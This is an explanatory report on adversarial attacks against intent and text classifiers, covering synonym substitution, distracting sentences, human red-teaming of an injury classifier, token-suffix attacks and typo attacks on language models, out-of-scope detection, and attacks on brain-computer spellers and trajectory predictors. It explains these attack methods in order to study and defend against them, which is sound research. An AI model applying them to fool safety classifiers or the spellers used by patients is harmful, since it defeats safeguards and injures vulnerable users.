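Morris and colleagues argued that asking whether two sentences are "similar" is too lenient, since people may call sentences similar if they differ by only a few words. They instead had people rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier synonym attack averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). Half of TextFooler's edits also increased the number of errors found by a grammar checker.

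In one example, TextFooler altered a sentence that praised a film's makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The new version said "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's classification changed from positive to negative. That change is hard to call a mistake, because "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its checks until human judges accepted the results. The attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The remaining failures were real. In one, the classification changed when "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" became "Skip the films…".

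Other studies found the same weakness. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that a large share of the replacements produced by four common word-substitution methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Some attacks use a language model to choose the replacement, but *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that a word can fit its context and still mean something else. For example, replacing "excellent" with "awful" in "the food was excellent" produces an equally natural sentence with the opposite meaning.

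*Double Perturbation* (2021) found a milder result when it asked people to judge the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their judgment stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences and for 71% of the sentences that the attack had identified as vulnerable. Most of the swaps were therefore fair tests of a classifier, but they changed people's judgment more often in the sentences the attack found.

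Much of the published damage from synonym attacks therefore comes from loose checking, and "under 20%" is a better guide to what acceptable synonyms did to BERT than "over 80%". Acceptable rewording could do more damage than that, because strict automatic checks also reject some good paraphrases and neither attack rewrites whole sentences. Checks for intent models would have to be even stricter, because "freeze my card" and "cancel my card" might well pass a test of general similarity, but a bank should respond to them differently.

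### Distracting sentences

Synonym attacks test whether a model reacts to changes it should ignore. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested whether models miss changes that matter. The systems read a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, then pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. Jia and Liang added a final sentence to the paragraph that looked like an answer to the question but was about something else.

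A program drafted the added sentence by changing names, numbers or adjectives in the question, inventing an answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. This method avoids the problem of preserving meaning because it leaves the original text unchanged. The attack then tried up to five versions on the system and kept the most damaging one.

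In one example, the question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. When the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the paragraph, the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when an attack added a sentence to the text. F1 measures how far the words in a system's answer overlap with those in the correct one, and a perfect match scores 100. In four systems that Jia and Liang analysed, 96.6% of the new wrong answers were taken from the added sentence. People's score fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because the attack kept the worst of several attempts and so also picked up ordinary mistakes. With a single added sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2.

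Retraining one system on such sentences helped much less when the attack changed. Its score under the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, with almost no loss on unaltered paragraphs. Jia and Liang then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of invented answers. The retrained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the invented answers it had seen in training.

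All sixteen systems are older than BERT, so the drop to 36.4 is not an estimate for current models. The retraining experiment also used only one system, but it takes little work, and researchers ought to run it on any adversarially trained model. Later defences have failed versions of it.

### People as attackers: the injury classifier

An attacker who wants to cause a failure has no reason to start from an existing text, and *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) did not require one. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a classifier that would almost never miss an injury. It read a three-sentence story excerpt and a proposed next sentence, and had to flag the sentence if it introduced an injury to a character. Contractors could write anything, as long as other people agreed it described an injury and the classifier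 did not flag it.

Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, mostly harmless, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 of the new training examples by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks to make another 12,514. Contractors made the last 4,904 using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and ranked replacements by how much each would lower the classifier's score.

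The measure of success was the average time contractors took to find a new failure. With the tool, this rose from 13 minutes (95% confidence interval 12 to 14) for the original classifier to 26 minutes (24 to 29) for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes (16 to 24) to 44 minutes (31 to 67). Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but the tool roughly offset that increase, since contractors took 26 minutes to break the final classifier with the tool, compared with 20 minutes to break the original without it.

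Retraining did not measurably change performance on ordinary inputs. In a fresh set of about 100,000 examples, every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries. They kept misses this low by flagging anything with a score above about 0.2%, which also meant rejecting around a quarter of harmless sentences. With so few misses, the test could not have shown whether retraining had halved or doubled the error rate.

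The contractors' successful attacks on the final classifier were mostly borderline cases, such as a scene that only implied an earlier death. When the researchers used the tool themselves, however, they found failures with direct and obvious injuries. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), called the tone of the team's original announcement too positive. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which is close to what Jia and Liang had seen five years earlier. The project used a small classifier, with 304 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and one definition of harm. This amount of adversarial training was not enough, but the result is little guide to what a larger effort would achieve.

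### Larger models, more training and more reasoning

Models have grown much larger since then. The broadest test of whether size makes classifiers more robust is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024, revised 2025). They trained classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The six tasks included spam detection, film reviews and two sets of human preference comparisons. The main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to add at the end of the text. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary errors would not count as successful attacks.

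Increasing model size alone did not reliably make classifiers more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and comparisons of harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on comparisons of helpfulness.

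Adversarial training improved robustness much more. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly altered texts to the pool of training examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but more computation overall, because each round uses more.

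The attacker can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how this grows as the defender uses more for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size they studied. If the slope were 0.7, an invented value, doubling the defender's compute would force the attacker to use 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as much. If both doubled their compute, the attacker would gain. Attacking larger models did take more compute relative to defending them, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain the advantage if this trend continued, though that extrapolates well beyond the largest model in the study.

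The gains also depended on where the attack put its tokens. When models trained against additions at the end of the text were tested with additions nine-tenths of the way through, the large ones kept most of their robustness and the small ones kept less. When the additions came at the start, no model kept much. Moving the attack to the other end of the text had also defeated the training in Jia and Liang's experiment seven years earlier, which used many thousands of times less computation.

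All three attacks in the study add strings of tokens to an otherwise unchanged text. The study did not test rewording by real users, and its largest classifiers are small by 2026 standards.

Another possible defence is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Across a variety of attacks, more reasoning made the models more robust without adversarial training for those tasks. In many cases the attack success rate approached zero as reasoning increased, though there were important exceptions.

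Later work narrowed the claim. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, assuming the intermediate reasoning stayed hidden. If it became accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size did not explain the pattern. The paper suggests this is because reasoning helps a model follow its instructions only if the attacked input is made of parts that resemble the model's training data.

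These three studies concern models that can write out their reasoning. A standard intent classifier or reward model reads the input once and returns a label or a score, so it has no reasoning to extend. The results would matter for a system that uses a reasoning model to infer what the user wants or to judge between two answers.

### Shortcuts and text from new sources

Language classifiers also fail on unaltered text. One cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right label in its training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes two cases. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "not" and "never" are disproportionately common in the contradictions, so a model can score well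 by looking for negation. It will then wrongly label a pair such as "The shop was closed on Monday" and "The shop was not open on Monday" as a contradiction. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the label correlates with mentions of gender and race, so a model may learn to treat the mention itself as toxic.

Jia and Liang's systems seem to have used a shortcut of this kind, matching words between the question and the paragraph. One system kept its correct answer under attack more often when the question shared an exact phrase with the original paragraph. The question and paragraph shared a four-word phrase in 41.5% of the cases where the answer stayed correct and 21.0% of those where it did not.

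An ordinary test set has the same regularities as the training data, so a model can score well on it by using shortcuts. To expose these shortcuts, researchers train a model on text from one source and test it on text from another. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this for 21 language models on eight tasks, with 15 outside datasets. Accuracy dropped significantly in every setting. BOSS, a 2023 benchmark, has a similar design. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each of its five tasks has one large training source, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment, and three different test sources.

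Models that did better on the familiar source in BOSS also tended to do better on the unfamiliar ones, according to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024). Similarly, accuracy fell on new ImageNet photographs, but the ranking of models barely changed. If this pattern holds, a standard test would be a reasonable way to choose between models, but not to predict how well the chosen one will do on unfamiliar inputs.

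A drop in accuracy on text from a new source is hard to interpret because several things change at once. The new text may be longer, harder or about other topics, and its annotators may have applied the labels differently. Only part of the drop therefore reflects a weakness in the model. Accuracy on new sources also reveals little about robustness to attacks, and vice versa. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats dataset biases, new domains and adversarial inputs as separate lines of research and notes a gap between adversarial tests and realistic shifts.

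As with CLIP, it is hard to know which inputs are unfamiliar to large language models, because their training data covers much of the public internet and is often secret. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two outside datasets were new to the models it tested.

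## How do dialogue systems handle requests they were not trained on?

A basic intent classifier assigns one of its listed purposes even to a request that matches none of them, and it may do so with high confidence.

### Why an unknown request gets a confident label

The classifier computes a score for each intent, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(intent i) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K))

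Here sᵢ is the score of intent i, and K is the number of intents. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a request that fits nothing still has its full share to distribute among the known intents. Suppose a banking chatbot knows three intents and gives two requests these invented scores:

| Request | Check balance | Transfer | Freeze card | Probabilities (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what's my balance" | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
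| "how are my sports teams doing" | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |

Every score for the sports question is five points lower, which is a sign that the question fits none of the intents. But softmax, like the Bradley-Terry formula, depends only on the gaps between scores, and the gaps are the same in both rows. The chatbot therefore answers the sports question with an account balance, with the same confidence as for the real balance request.

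A classifier can score one known intent well above the others on an unfamiliar request for a trivial reason. If most of the balance requests in the training data are questions and most of the other requests are commands, the word "how" may be enough to raise the balance score. Ordinary training only teaches the classifier to tell the known intents apart, and it includes no requests for which every score should be low.

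### The CLINC150 test

The dataset Larson and colleagues published in 2019, now usually called CLINC150, became the standard test for this problem. Earlier experiments mostly took their unfamiliar examples from other datasets or from classes left out of training, so the examples fell into a few coherent groups quite unlike the familiar ones. Larson and colleagues wanted out-of-scope requests that resembled the known ones in style and often in topic.

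The researchers asked crowd workers to write questions and commands as they would put them to an assistant, then sorted the results by hand into the 150 intents, which span ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking. In further tasks, workers rephrased requests or responded to a scenario, until each intent had 150 requests, with 100 for training, 20 for tuning and 30 for testing. All of a worker's requests for known intents went into the same one of these three sets, so a classifier couldn't do well just by recognising someone's phrasing.

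Workers wrote some of the out-of-scope requests by mistake, when a request they meant for one of the intents matched none of them. The rest came from prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four requests per prompt. Larson and colleagues kept 1,000 of the 1,200 requests for testing.

"An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction" (Larson et al., 2019) tested seven systems, including BERT, a simple linear classifier and two platforms for building chatbots, Google's DialogFlow and Rasa. It measured accuracy on known intents and out-of-scope recall, the share of out-of-scope requests that a system recognises as such. The paper emphasises recall because an out-of-scope request that goes unrecognised gets a completely wrong response, while a user whose valid request is rejected can try again.

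| System | How it detects out-of-scope requests | Accuracy on known intents | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialogFlow | Extra "out of scope" intent, 100 examples | 91.7% | 14.0% |
| Linear classifier | Extra intent, 100 examples | 91.0% | 14.5% |
| BERT | Extra intent, 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT | Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT | Extra intent, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
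| Rasa | Extra intent, 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

BERT classified nearly every known request correctly but missed between 41% and 60% of out-of-scope requests. Rasa had the best recall on these requests in the study, at 66.0%. Adding out-of-scope training examples helped. Halving the number of examples of each known intent also helped most systems, which suggests that the proportion of out-of-scope examples matters as well as their number.

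### Thresholds, distances and made-up outliers

The simplest way to detect unknown requests is to flag any request whose highest intent probability falls below a threshold. The developer tries several thresholds on a tuning set and keeps the one that works best. This catches requests for which the classifier gives no intent a high probability, but a threshold of 0.7 would miss the sports question, which scored 0.94.

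A threshold can also reject valid requests. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector in a chatbot platform that IBM sells to businesses. One of its examples is "I need to talk to a agent about my retirement account", sent to a chatbot that has one intent for reaching an agent and another for retirement accounts. If each intent gets a probability of 0.48, a threshold of 0.5 rejects the request, even though the chatbot supports both.

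Other methods measure how far a request is from the training data. An encoder, which is a network that turns text into a list of numbers, places requests with similar meanings close together. The IBM system stores a position for every training request, shifted towards the average position of its intent. When a new request arrives, the system finds the nearest stored position, measures the distance d to it, and lowers the classifier's confidence accordingly:

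final confidence = (1 − f(d)) × original confidence

If d is 0.5 or more, f(d) equals d. Below that, f(d) = σ(a(d − 0.5)), where σ is the logistic function and a is a constant the developer can tune, so close matches lose very little confidence. The system rejects a request if its final confidence is under 0.2. If the sports question is at a distance of 0.8, its confidence drops from 0.94 to 0.19, and the system rejects it. If the retirement request is at a distance of 0.1 and a is 10, its confidence only drops from 0.48 to 0.47, and the system accepts it.

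On a benchmark that Qian and colleagues built from eight public datasets, the distance method detected an average of 79.3% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 65.2% for a plain confidence threshold. Accuracy on known intents was about 86% for both. Part of the gain probably came from extra data, because the distance method could use labelled examples of out-of-scope requests and the plain threshold could not. A separate classifier trained on those examples to distinguish in-scope from out-of-scope requests detected 74.2% of the out-of-scope ones.

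Many developers have no such examples, so Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, made their own. They took the encoded forms of two requests with different intents, h₁ and h₂, and mixed them:

h_outlier = θ·h₂ + (1 − θ)·h₁

Zhan and colleagues created artificial outliers by mixing the encodings of two requests with different intents. The second request gets a random weight θ between 0 and 1, and the first gets 1 − θ. If the requests are encoded as (1, 0) and (0, 1), a θ of 0.3 gives (0.7, 0.3), a point between the two intents that belongs to neither. They also used sentences from unrelated datasets, such as trivia questions and film reviews, as examples of requests far from every intent. They then trained a classifier with one extra class for all these outliers, so it didn't need a threshold to detect them.

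To test the method, the researchers withheld some of the CLINC150 intents during training and treated requests for those intents as unknown, along with the dataset's own out-of-scope requests. When trained on a quarter of the intents, the method labelled 88.4% of requests correctly, compared with 66.6% for a confidence threshold. When trained on three-quarters, it scored 88.1%, but the best competing method reached 86.3%, so the method helped most when the classifier was trained on few intents. The mixed outliers contributed much more than the borrowed sentences.

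*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas. The system encodes each request with both a general-purpose encoder and one adapted to unlabelled text from the chatbot's domain. It trains a small classifier on both kinds of outlier, then applies a confidence threshold of 0.7. The table shows results when three-quarters of the intents are known. BANKING77 contains customer questions to a bank, covering 77 intents. Each figure is an F1 score, which combines recall with precision (how often a label is correct when the system assigns it).

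| Method | CLINC150, known | CLINC150, unknown | BANKING77, known | BANKING77, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues' outliers | 86.7 | 79.6 | 85.1 | 59.9 |
| Learned boundary around each intent | 88.4 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 69.4 |
| DROID | 93.2 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.2 |

DROID's lead on unknown banking requests is probably less impressive than it looks, because Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests to every test set. The hidden banking intents contribute only about 760 test requests at this setting, so roughly 60% of the unknown requests came from a general assistant dataset and were mostly not about banking. DROID could have reached its F1 score of 91.2 on this mixture while missing about 40% of the unknown requests about banking.

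The paper's findings also call for caution because it gives identical results for a plain confidence threshold on CLINC150 and on a set of programming questions, which looks like a copying error. It also says in one place that only known intents were used to set DROID's threshold, but in another that the tuning data included borrowed outliers.

### Requests close to a known intent

CLINC150's out-of-scope requests include "create a contact labeled mom". Sending texts is one of its known intents, as in "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way". Both requests are about a phone and the same person, but an assistant that can send texts may not be able to create a contact.

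Qian and colleagues give a similar example. A chatbot's training data includes the question "Can I buy a cell phone ?", and its developer has listed "galaxy" as another word for a phone. A question about galaxies of stars shares that word, but the rest of the sentence shows that it isn't about phones. A question about the latest Galaxy model is much harder to reject because it is about phones and differs from the training question only in what the customer wants to know.

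Each detection method has trouble with requests like these. The classifier's confidence is high because one intent fits far better than the others. The requests are also close to the training data, so a distance limit strict enough to reject the question about the latest model might also reject "do you sell Galaxy phones", a valid way of asking to buy one. Mixed outliers lie between two known intents, while an unsupported request may lie right next to a single intent, and borrowed trivia questions are too far from such requests to help.

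*Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) tested this on two new datasets and found that pretrained models such as BERT were not robust to unknown requests from the same domain as the known ones. The *DROID* comparison is consistent with this finding. The method that learns a boundary around each intent scored 86.0 on unknown requests in CLINC150, which spans ten domains, and 69.4 in BANKING77, which covers one. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the similarity between unknown and known requests may not explain the whole difference.

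Better encoders improve the detection of out-of-scope requests only to a limited extent, because scope depends on what the company has built, which can't be inferred from a request's wording. A developer has to supply that information, for instance by listing related actions that the chatbot does not support. The classifier also often misclassifies requests from people who deliberately disguise their purpose, since it has little information besides their words.

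### Rewordings and typing errors

A request can also be unfamiliar because of its wording, even if its purpose is on the list. Assistants usually need the details of a request as well as its intent, so many systems also label those details, which are called slots. In "What's the weather in Sydney today", the intent is to look up the weather, and the slots are a place (Sydney) and a time (today).

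Einolghozati, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, tested a neural network on requests about weather and alarms. They paraphrased the requests, mainly by translating each one into Czech or Spanish and back, and kept only the paraphrases that changed the network's predicted intent. They had people remove any that made no sense and relabel the rest, because translation might change the intent itself, for example by turning "cancel the alarm" into "pause the alarm".

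The network got the intent and every slot right on 87.1% of ordinary requests but only 29.2% of the selected paraphrases, one of which changed "are the roads icy" to "are there icy roads". The test set contains only paraphrases that had already changed the network's answer, so the 29.2% does not measure how often rewording causes errors in general. An ensemble of five such networks scored only 31.2%, which shows that the failures were not quirks of a single training run. Training on back-translated requests raised the score on the paraphrases to 40.3% but lowered the score on ordinary requests by 0.7 points.

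More recent models still make more mistakes when requests contain typing errors. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) fine-tuned an open model called Laya on MASSIVE, a multilingual dataset of voice assistant requests with 60 intents. The model labelled 97.3% of clean English requests correctly, and 94.9% when random typing errors affected a tenth of the words.

Deliberately chosen typos changed far more decisions. Brom ran a search that added one typo at a time, always picking the one that most reduced the probability of the original answer. On 200 Portuguese requests, one typo changed the decision in 27.5% of cases, two in 59% and three in 77.5%. Results in English were similar. High confidence did not protect decisions from the attack. The median confidence in those that changed had been 0.9999 beforehand.

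In one English example, misspelling "open temperature" as "open temprature" changed the predicted intent from a weather query to playing music. The model's confidence in the wrong intent was only 0.33, so a confidence threshold would have caught the mistake. But in the two Portuguese examples that Brom gives, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was 0.90 and 0.92.

Even random typos can undermine a threshold. Companies may set one so that the decisions a system makes alone reach a target accuracy, such as 95%, and pass the remaining requests to a person. Brom set thresholds on many random samples of clean requests and applied them to noisy ones. In 11 of the 12 noise conditions that included typos, the fine-tuned model missed the target for at least 95% of those samples. Overall accuracy fell by only a few points, but much of the drop came from requests that the system decided alone.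 Adding typing errors to the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy in Portuguese without measurable harm on clean text.

A change of language had a similar effect on Jev, a commercial model. With thresholds set on English requests, it reliably met the 95% target in only 8 of 51 other language versions of MASSIVE. Its average confidence stayed close to its accuracy in all 51. But it had accepted over 99% of English requests with accuracy only slightly above the target, so a drop of about one point was enough to miss it.

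### Large language models as intent classifiers

A developer can now list the intents in a language model's prompt and ask the model to choose one, instead of training a classifier. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes prompts that also define an "out of scope" label, so detecting out-of-scope requests needs no separate step. Researchers call this approach zero-shot classification if the prompt includes no labelled examples.

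*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, with RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT) fine-tuned on CLINC150. RoBERTa recognised 58.1% of the out-of-scope requests, almost the same as BERT in 2019. Haiku recognised 85.6%, but it was less accurate than RoBERTa on known intents (89.2% compared with 96.0%). CLINC150 has been public for years, so Haiku may have been trained on some of it.

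Overall accuracy was nearly equal, at 88.5% for Haiku and 89.1% for RoBERTa. Haiku made about 300 more mistakes than RoBERTa on the 4,500 known requests, but 275 fewer on the 1,000 unknown ones. At these error rates, Haiku would make fewer mistakes overall if more than about 20% of requests were unknown. In practice, mistakes are not equally serious, since a wrong bank transfer is worse than an unnecessary "sorry, I can't help with that".

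The language model had a clearer advantage when the list of intents changed. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two halves, as if they belonged to different apps, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one half. It scored 96.8% on those intents and 0% on the others, because it could not output labels it had never been given. Haiku scored about 94% on each half when its prompt listed that half's intents, so supporting a new intent can be as simple as adding a line to the prompt.

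Haiku also handled speech recognition errors fairly well. Its accuracy on 120 spoken requests fell from 98.3% to 92.5% under the heaviest background noise, while that of a simple word-count classifier fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. The study did not include RoBERTa in that test, so the result does not show that language models handle such errors better than fine-tuned networks.

Smaller open models vary widely in how well they handle typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Among the 28 that classified more than 30% of clean MASSIVE requests correctly, random typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean requests, lost 11.7 points, while the closely related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least. The study used only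 one random set of typos, so the exact ranking of the models may change with a different set.

They also report that converting requests to lower case changed the scores of all of those models by exactly 0.0 points, and conclude that it does no harm. But Brom notes that MASSIVE is already in lower case, so the conversion probably left the requests unchanged. Testing its effect would require a dataset with ordinary capital letters.

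Real spelling mistakes may do less damage than random ones. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) tested nine language models on three kinds of test, including intent classification, with inserted mistakes that people had made and corrected on Wikipedia in six languages. The models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average. The comparison is loose because the other study used different models and tasks.

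Some of the open models' mistakes probably come from the labels. For 21 of the 41 models, the most common error was labeling a request to play music as a question about music. So many unrelated models most likely make this mistake because the two intents overlap or because their short names don't make the difference clear. Longer descriptions in the prompt might help, though Ganesh and colleagues did not test this.

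Language models are also slow. Haiku's median response time was 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) proposes a compromise in which a fast classifier handles the requests it classifies with high confidence and sends the rest to a language model, along with a few candidate intents. The language model picks one of these intents or answers "out of scope". Training the language model requires no real out-of-scope requests. For each known request, the developers add a training example that lists only wrong intents, which makes "out of scope" the right answer.

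This arrangement saves time and money, but it depends on the fast classifier having low confidence when it is wrong. If it classifies the sports question with a confidence of 0.94, the question never reaches the language model.

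## Can intent read from brain signals, movement or browsing history be distorted?

Some intent models work from a record of someone's bodily activity or behaviour, such as electrical activity at the scalp, the path of a car or a list of films watched. Few people could tell from such a record what the person wanted, so researchers can't judge an alteration by asking whether it keeps the meaning, as they can with a written request. Instead, they require a change to a brain signal to be faint, a car's altered path to be drivable, and a change to a viewing history to affect only a few entries. The main studies used stored data or simulation, and none attacked a system that someone was using at the time.

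### Brain-computer spellers

A brain-computer speller lets someone type by looking at characters on a screen. It is mainly useful to people who can't speak or move, for example because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), and software uses it to estimate which character the person wants.

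A P300 speller shows 36 characters in a six-by-six grid and flashes the rows and columns one at a time. When a row or column containing the character the user wants flashes, the voltage at the scalp rises about 250 to 500 milliseconds later, a response called the P300. A classifier estimates the probability that the 600 milliseconds of signal after each flash contain a P300. The speller picks the row and the column with the strongest evidence and types the character where they cross. A single response is hard to tell from background activity, so the speller repeats the flashes. With 15 rounds of 12 flashes, at 175 milliseconds each, one character takes 31.5 seconds.

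A steady-state speller is faster because all its characters flicker at once, each at its own frequency. Looking at a character that flickers 8.6 times a second produces brain activity at the same frequency, called a steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). The software compares the EEG with a reference wave for each frequency and types the character whose wave fits best.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, attacked both kinds. They used earlier recordings from the same user to compute fixed patterns in advance, which an attacker could add to new signals as they arrive. Image attacks usually compute a change for one particular image, but that method doesn't work on live brain signals because the speller has already used the signal by the time the attacker has all of it.

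To attack the P300 speller, the researchers took every stretch of training EEG without a P300 and used the classifier's gradient to find the change that would make it look most like a stretch with one. They added these changes together and cut the result to a 350-millisecond pattern. If an attacker inserts this pattern after each flash of the fifth row and the second column, the speller tends to type the character where they cross, whatever the user is looking at. For the steady-state speller, the researchers made one pattern for each of its 40 characters, adjusting it until the altered recordings matched that character's reference wave.

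The study reports the power of the EEG relative to the added pattern in decibels. At 25 decibels, the EEG has about 316 times the power of the pattern, so the pattern's amplitude is about 6% of the signal's. The steady-state patterns were close to that level. The P300 patterns ranged from 21 to 26 decibels while they were present. Plots of the EEG with and without them almost overlap.

The table gives results for the P300 speller with 15 rounds of flashes and for the steady-state speller averaged over eight users. The random noise had about the same power as the attack.

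| Speller | Correct, unaltered EEG | Correct, random noise | Correct, under attack | Attacker's character typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, user A | 91% | 92% | 4% | 95% |
| P300, user B | 93% | 91% | 5% | 91% |
| Steady-state, eight users | 87% | 86% | 22% | 80% |

The success rates behind the steady-state average varied widely between people. The attack produced the attacker's chosen character every time for three users but only 17% of the time for another. On P300 recordings from eight people with ALS, its success rate ranged from 3% to 100%. Under attack, four of these patients would have typed 10% or less of their characters correctly, while one would still have typed 98% correctly.

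Repeating the flashes does not protect the user. Increasing the rounds of flashes from 5 to 15 raised user A's accuracy on unaltered EEG from 64% to 91%, but it also raised the attack's success rate from 83% to 95%, because each extra round gives the attacker another chance to insert the pattern.

Refining the speller's software didn't protect it either. Zhang and colleagues tested the patterns they had made for the steady-state speller on a refined version of its method, which was slightly more accurate on unaltered EEG (90% compared with 87%). The patterns succeeded 97% of the time against the refined version, compared with 80% against the original. For the user who had resisted the attack, the success rate rose from 17% to 90%. The original method was vulnerable even though it needs no training examples and only fits a weighting of the electrodes to each new signal.

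An attacker would need a way to add a signal between the electrodes and the software. For a P300 speller, they would also need recordings of that particular user, because patterns made from one patient's EEG had almost no effect on another's speller. They would have to time the signal exactly too, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding the timing of the flashes might be a partial defence. Steady-state patterns tolerate delays and usually work on other users, so they are the more practical threat.

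All these tests altered stored recordings, so the users had no chance to react. Someone using a live speller would see the wrong letters appear and probably stop typing. But stopping would do little to help a person who has no other way to communicate, and their doctors might then conclude that they can't communicate at all.

Spellers' accuracy also varies between users when nobody is attacking. The eight steady-state users were the most accurate of 35, and the lowest of the eight scored 80%, so the other 27 presumably scored no higher. A single wave at a randomly chosen flicker frequency, about as strong as the attack but not designed to produce a particular letter, also lowered accuracy to between 48% and 84%. The researchers trained each P300 classifier on the person who would use it, so their results don't cover the harder case of a new user.

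### Predicted paths on the road

A self-driving car has to estimate what nearby drivers are about to do, such as turn, stop or change lanes. Many prediction models take the recent positions of each vehicle and output its likely positions over the next few seconds, without naming the manoeuvre. The car's planner works from those predicted positions. If the predicted path crosses a lane marking, the planner will treat the driver as intending to change lanes. In nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, a model typically receives four positions half a second apart and predicts the next twelve, which cover six seconds. The usual measure of error is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions.

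The attacker here is the driver whose intention the model estimates. This driver tries to make the model in another car mispredict their next move by driving slightly oddly, so the altered path has to be one that a real car can follow.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) let attacks move each of a car's positions by up to 1 metre. Lanes in their data were about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. They also kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the average in the data. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the attacks raised the average error by 167%, and 62% of them shifted the predicted path by more than half a lane on average.

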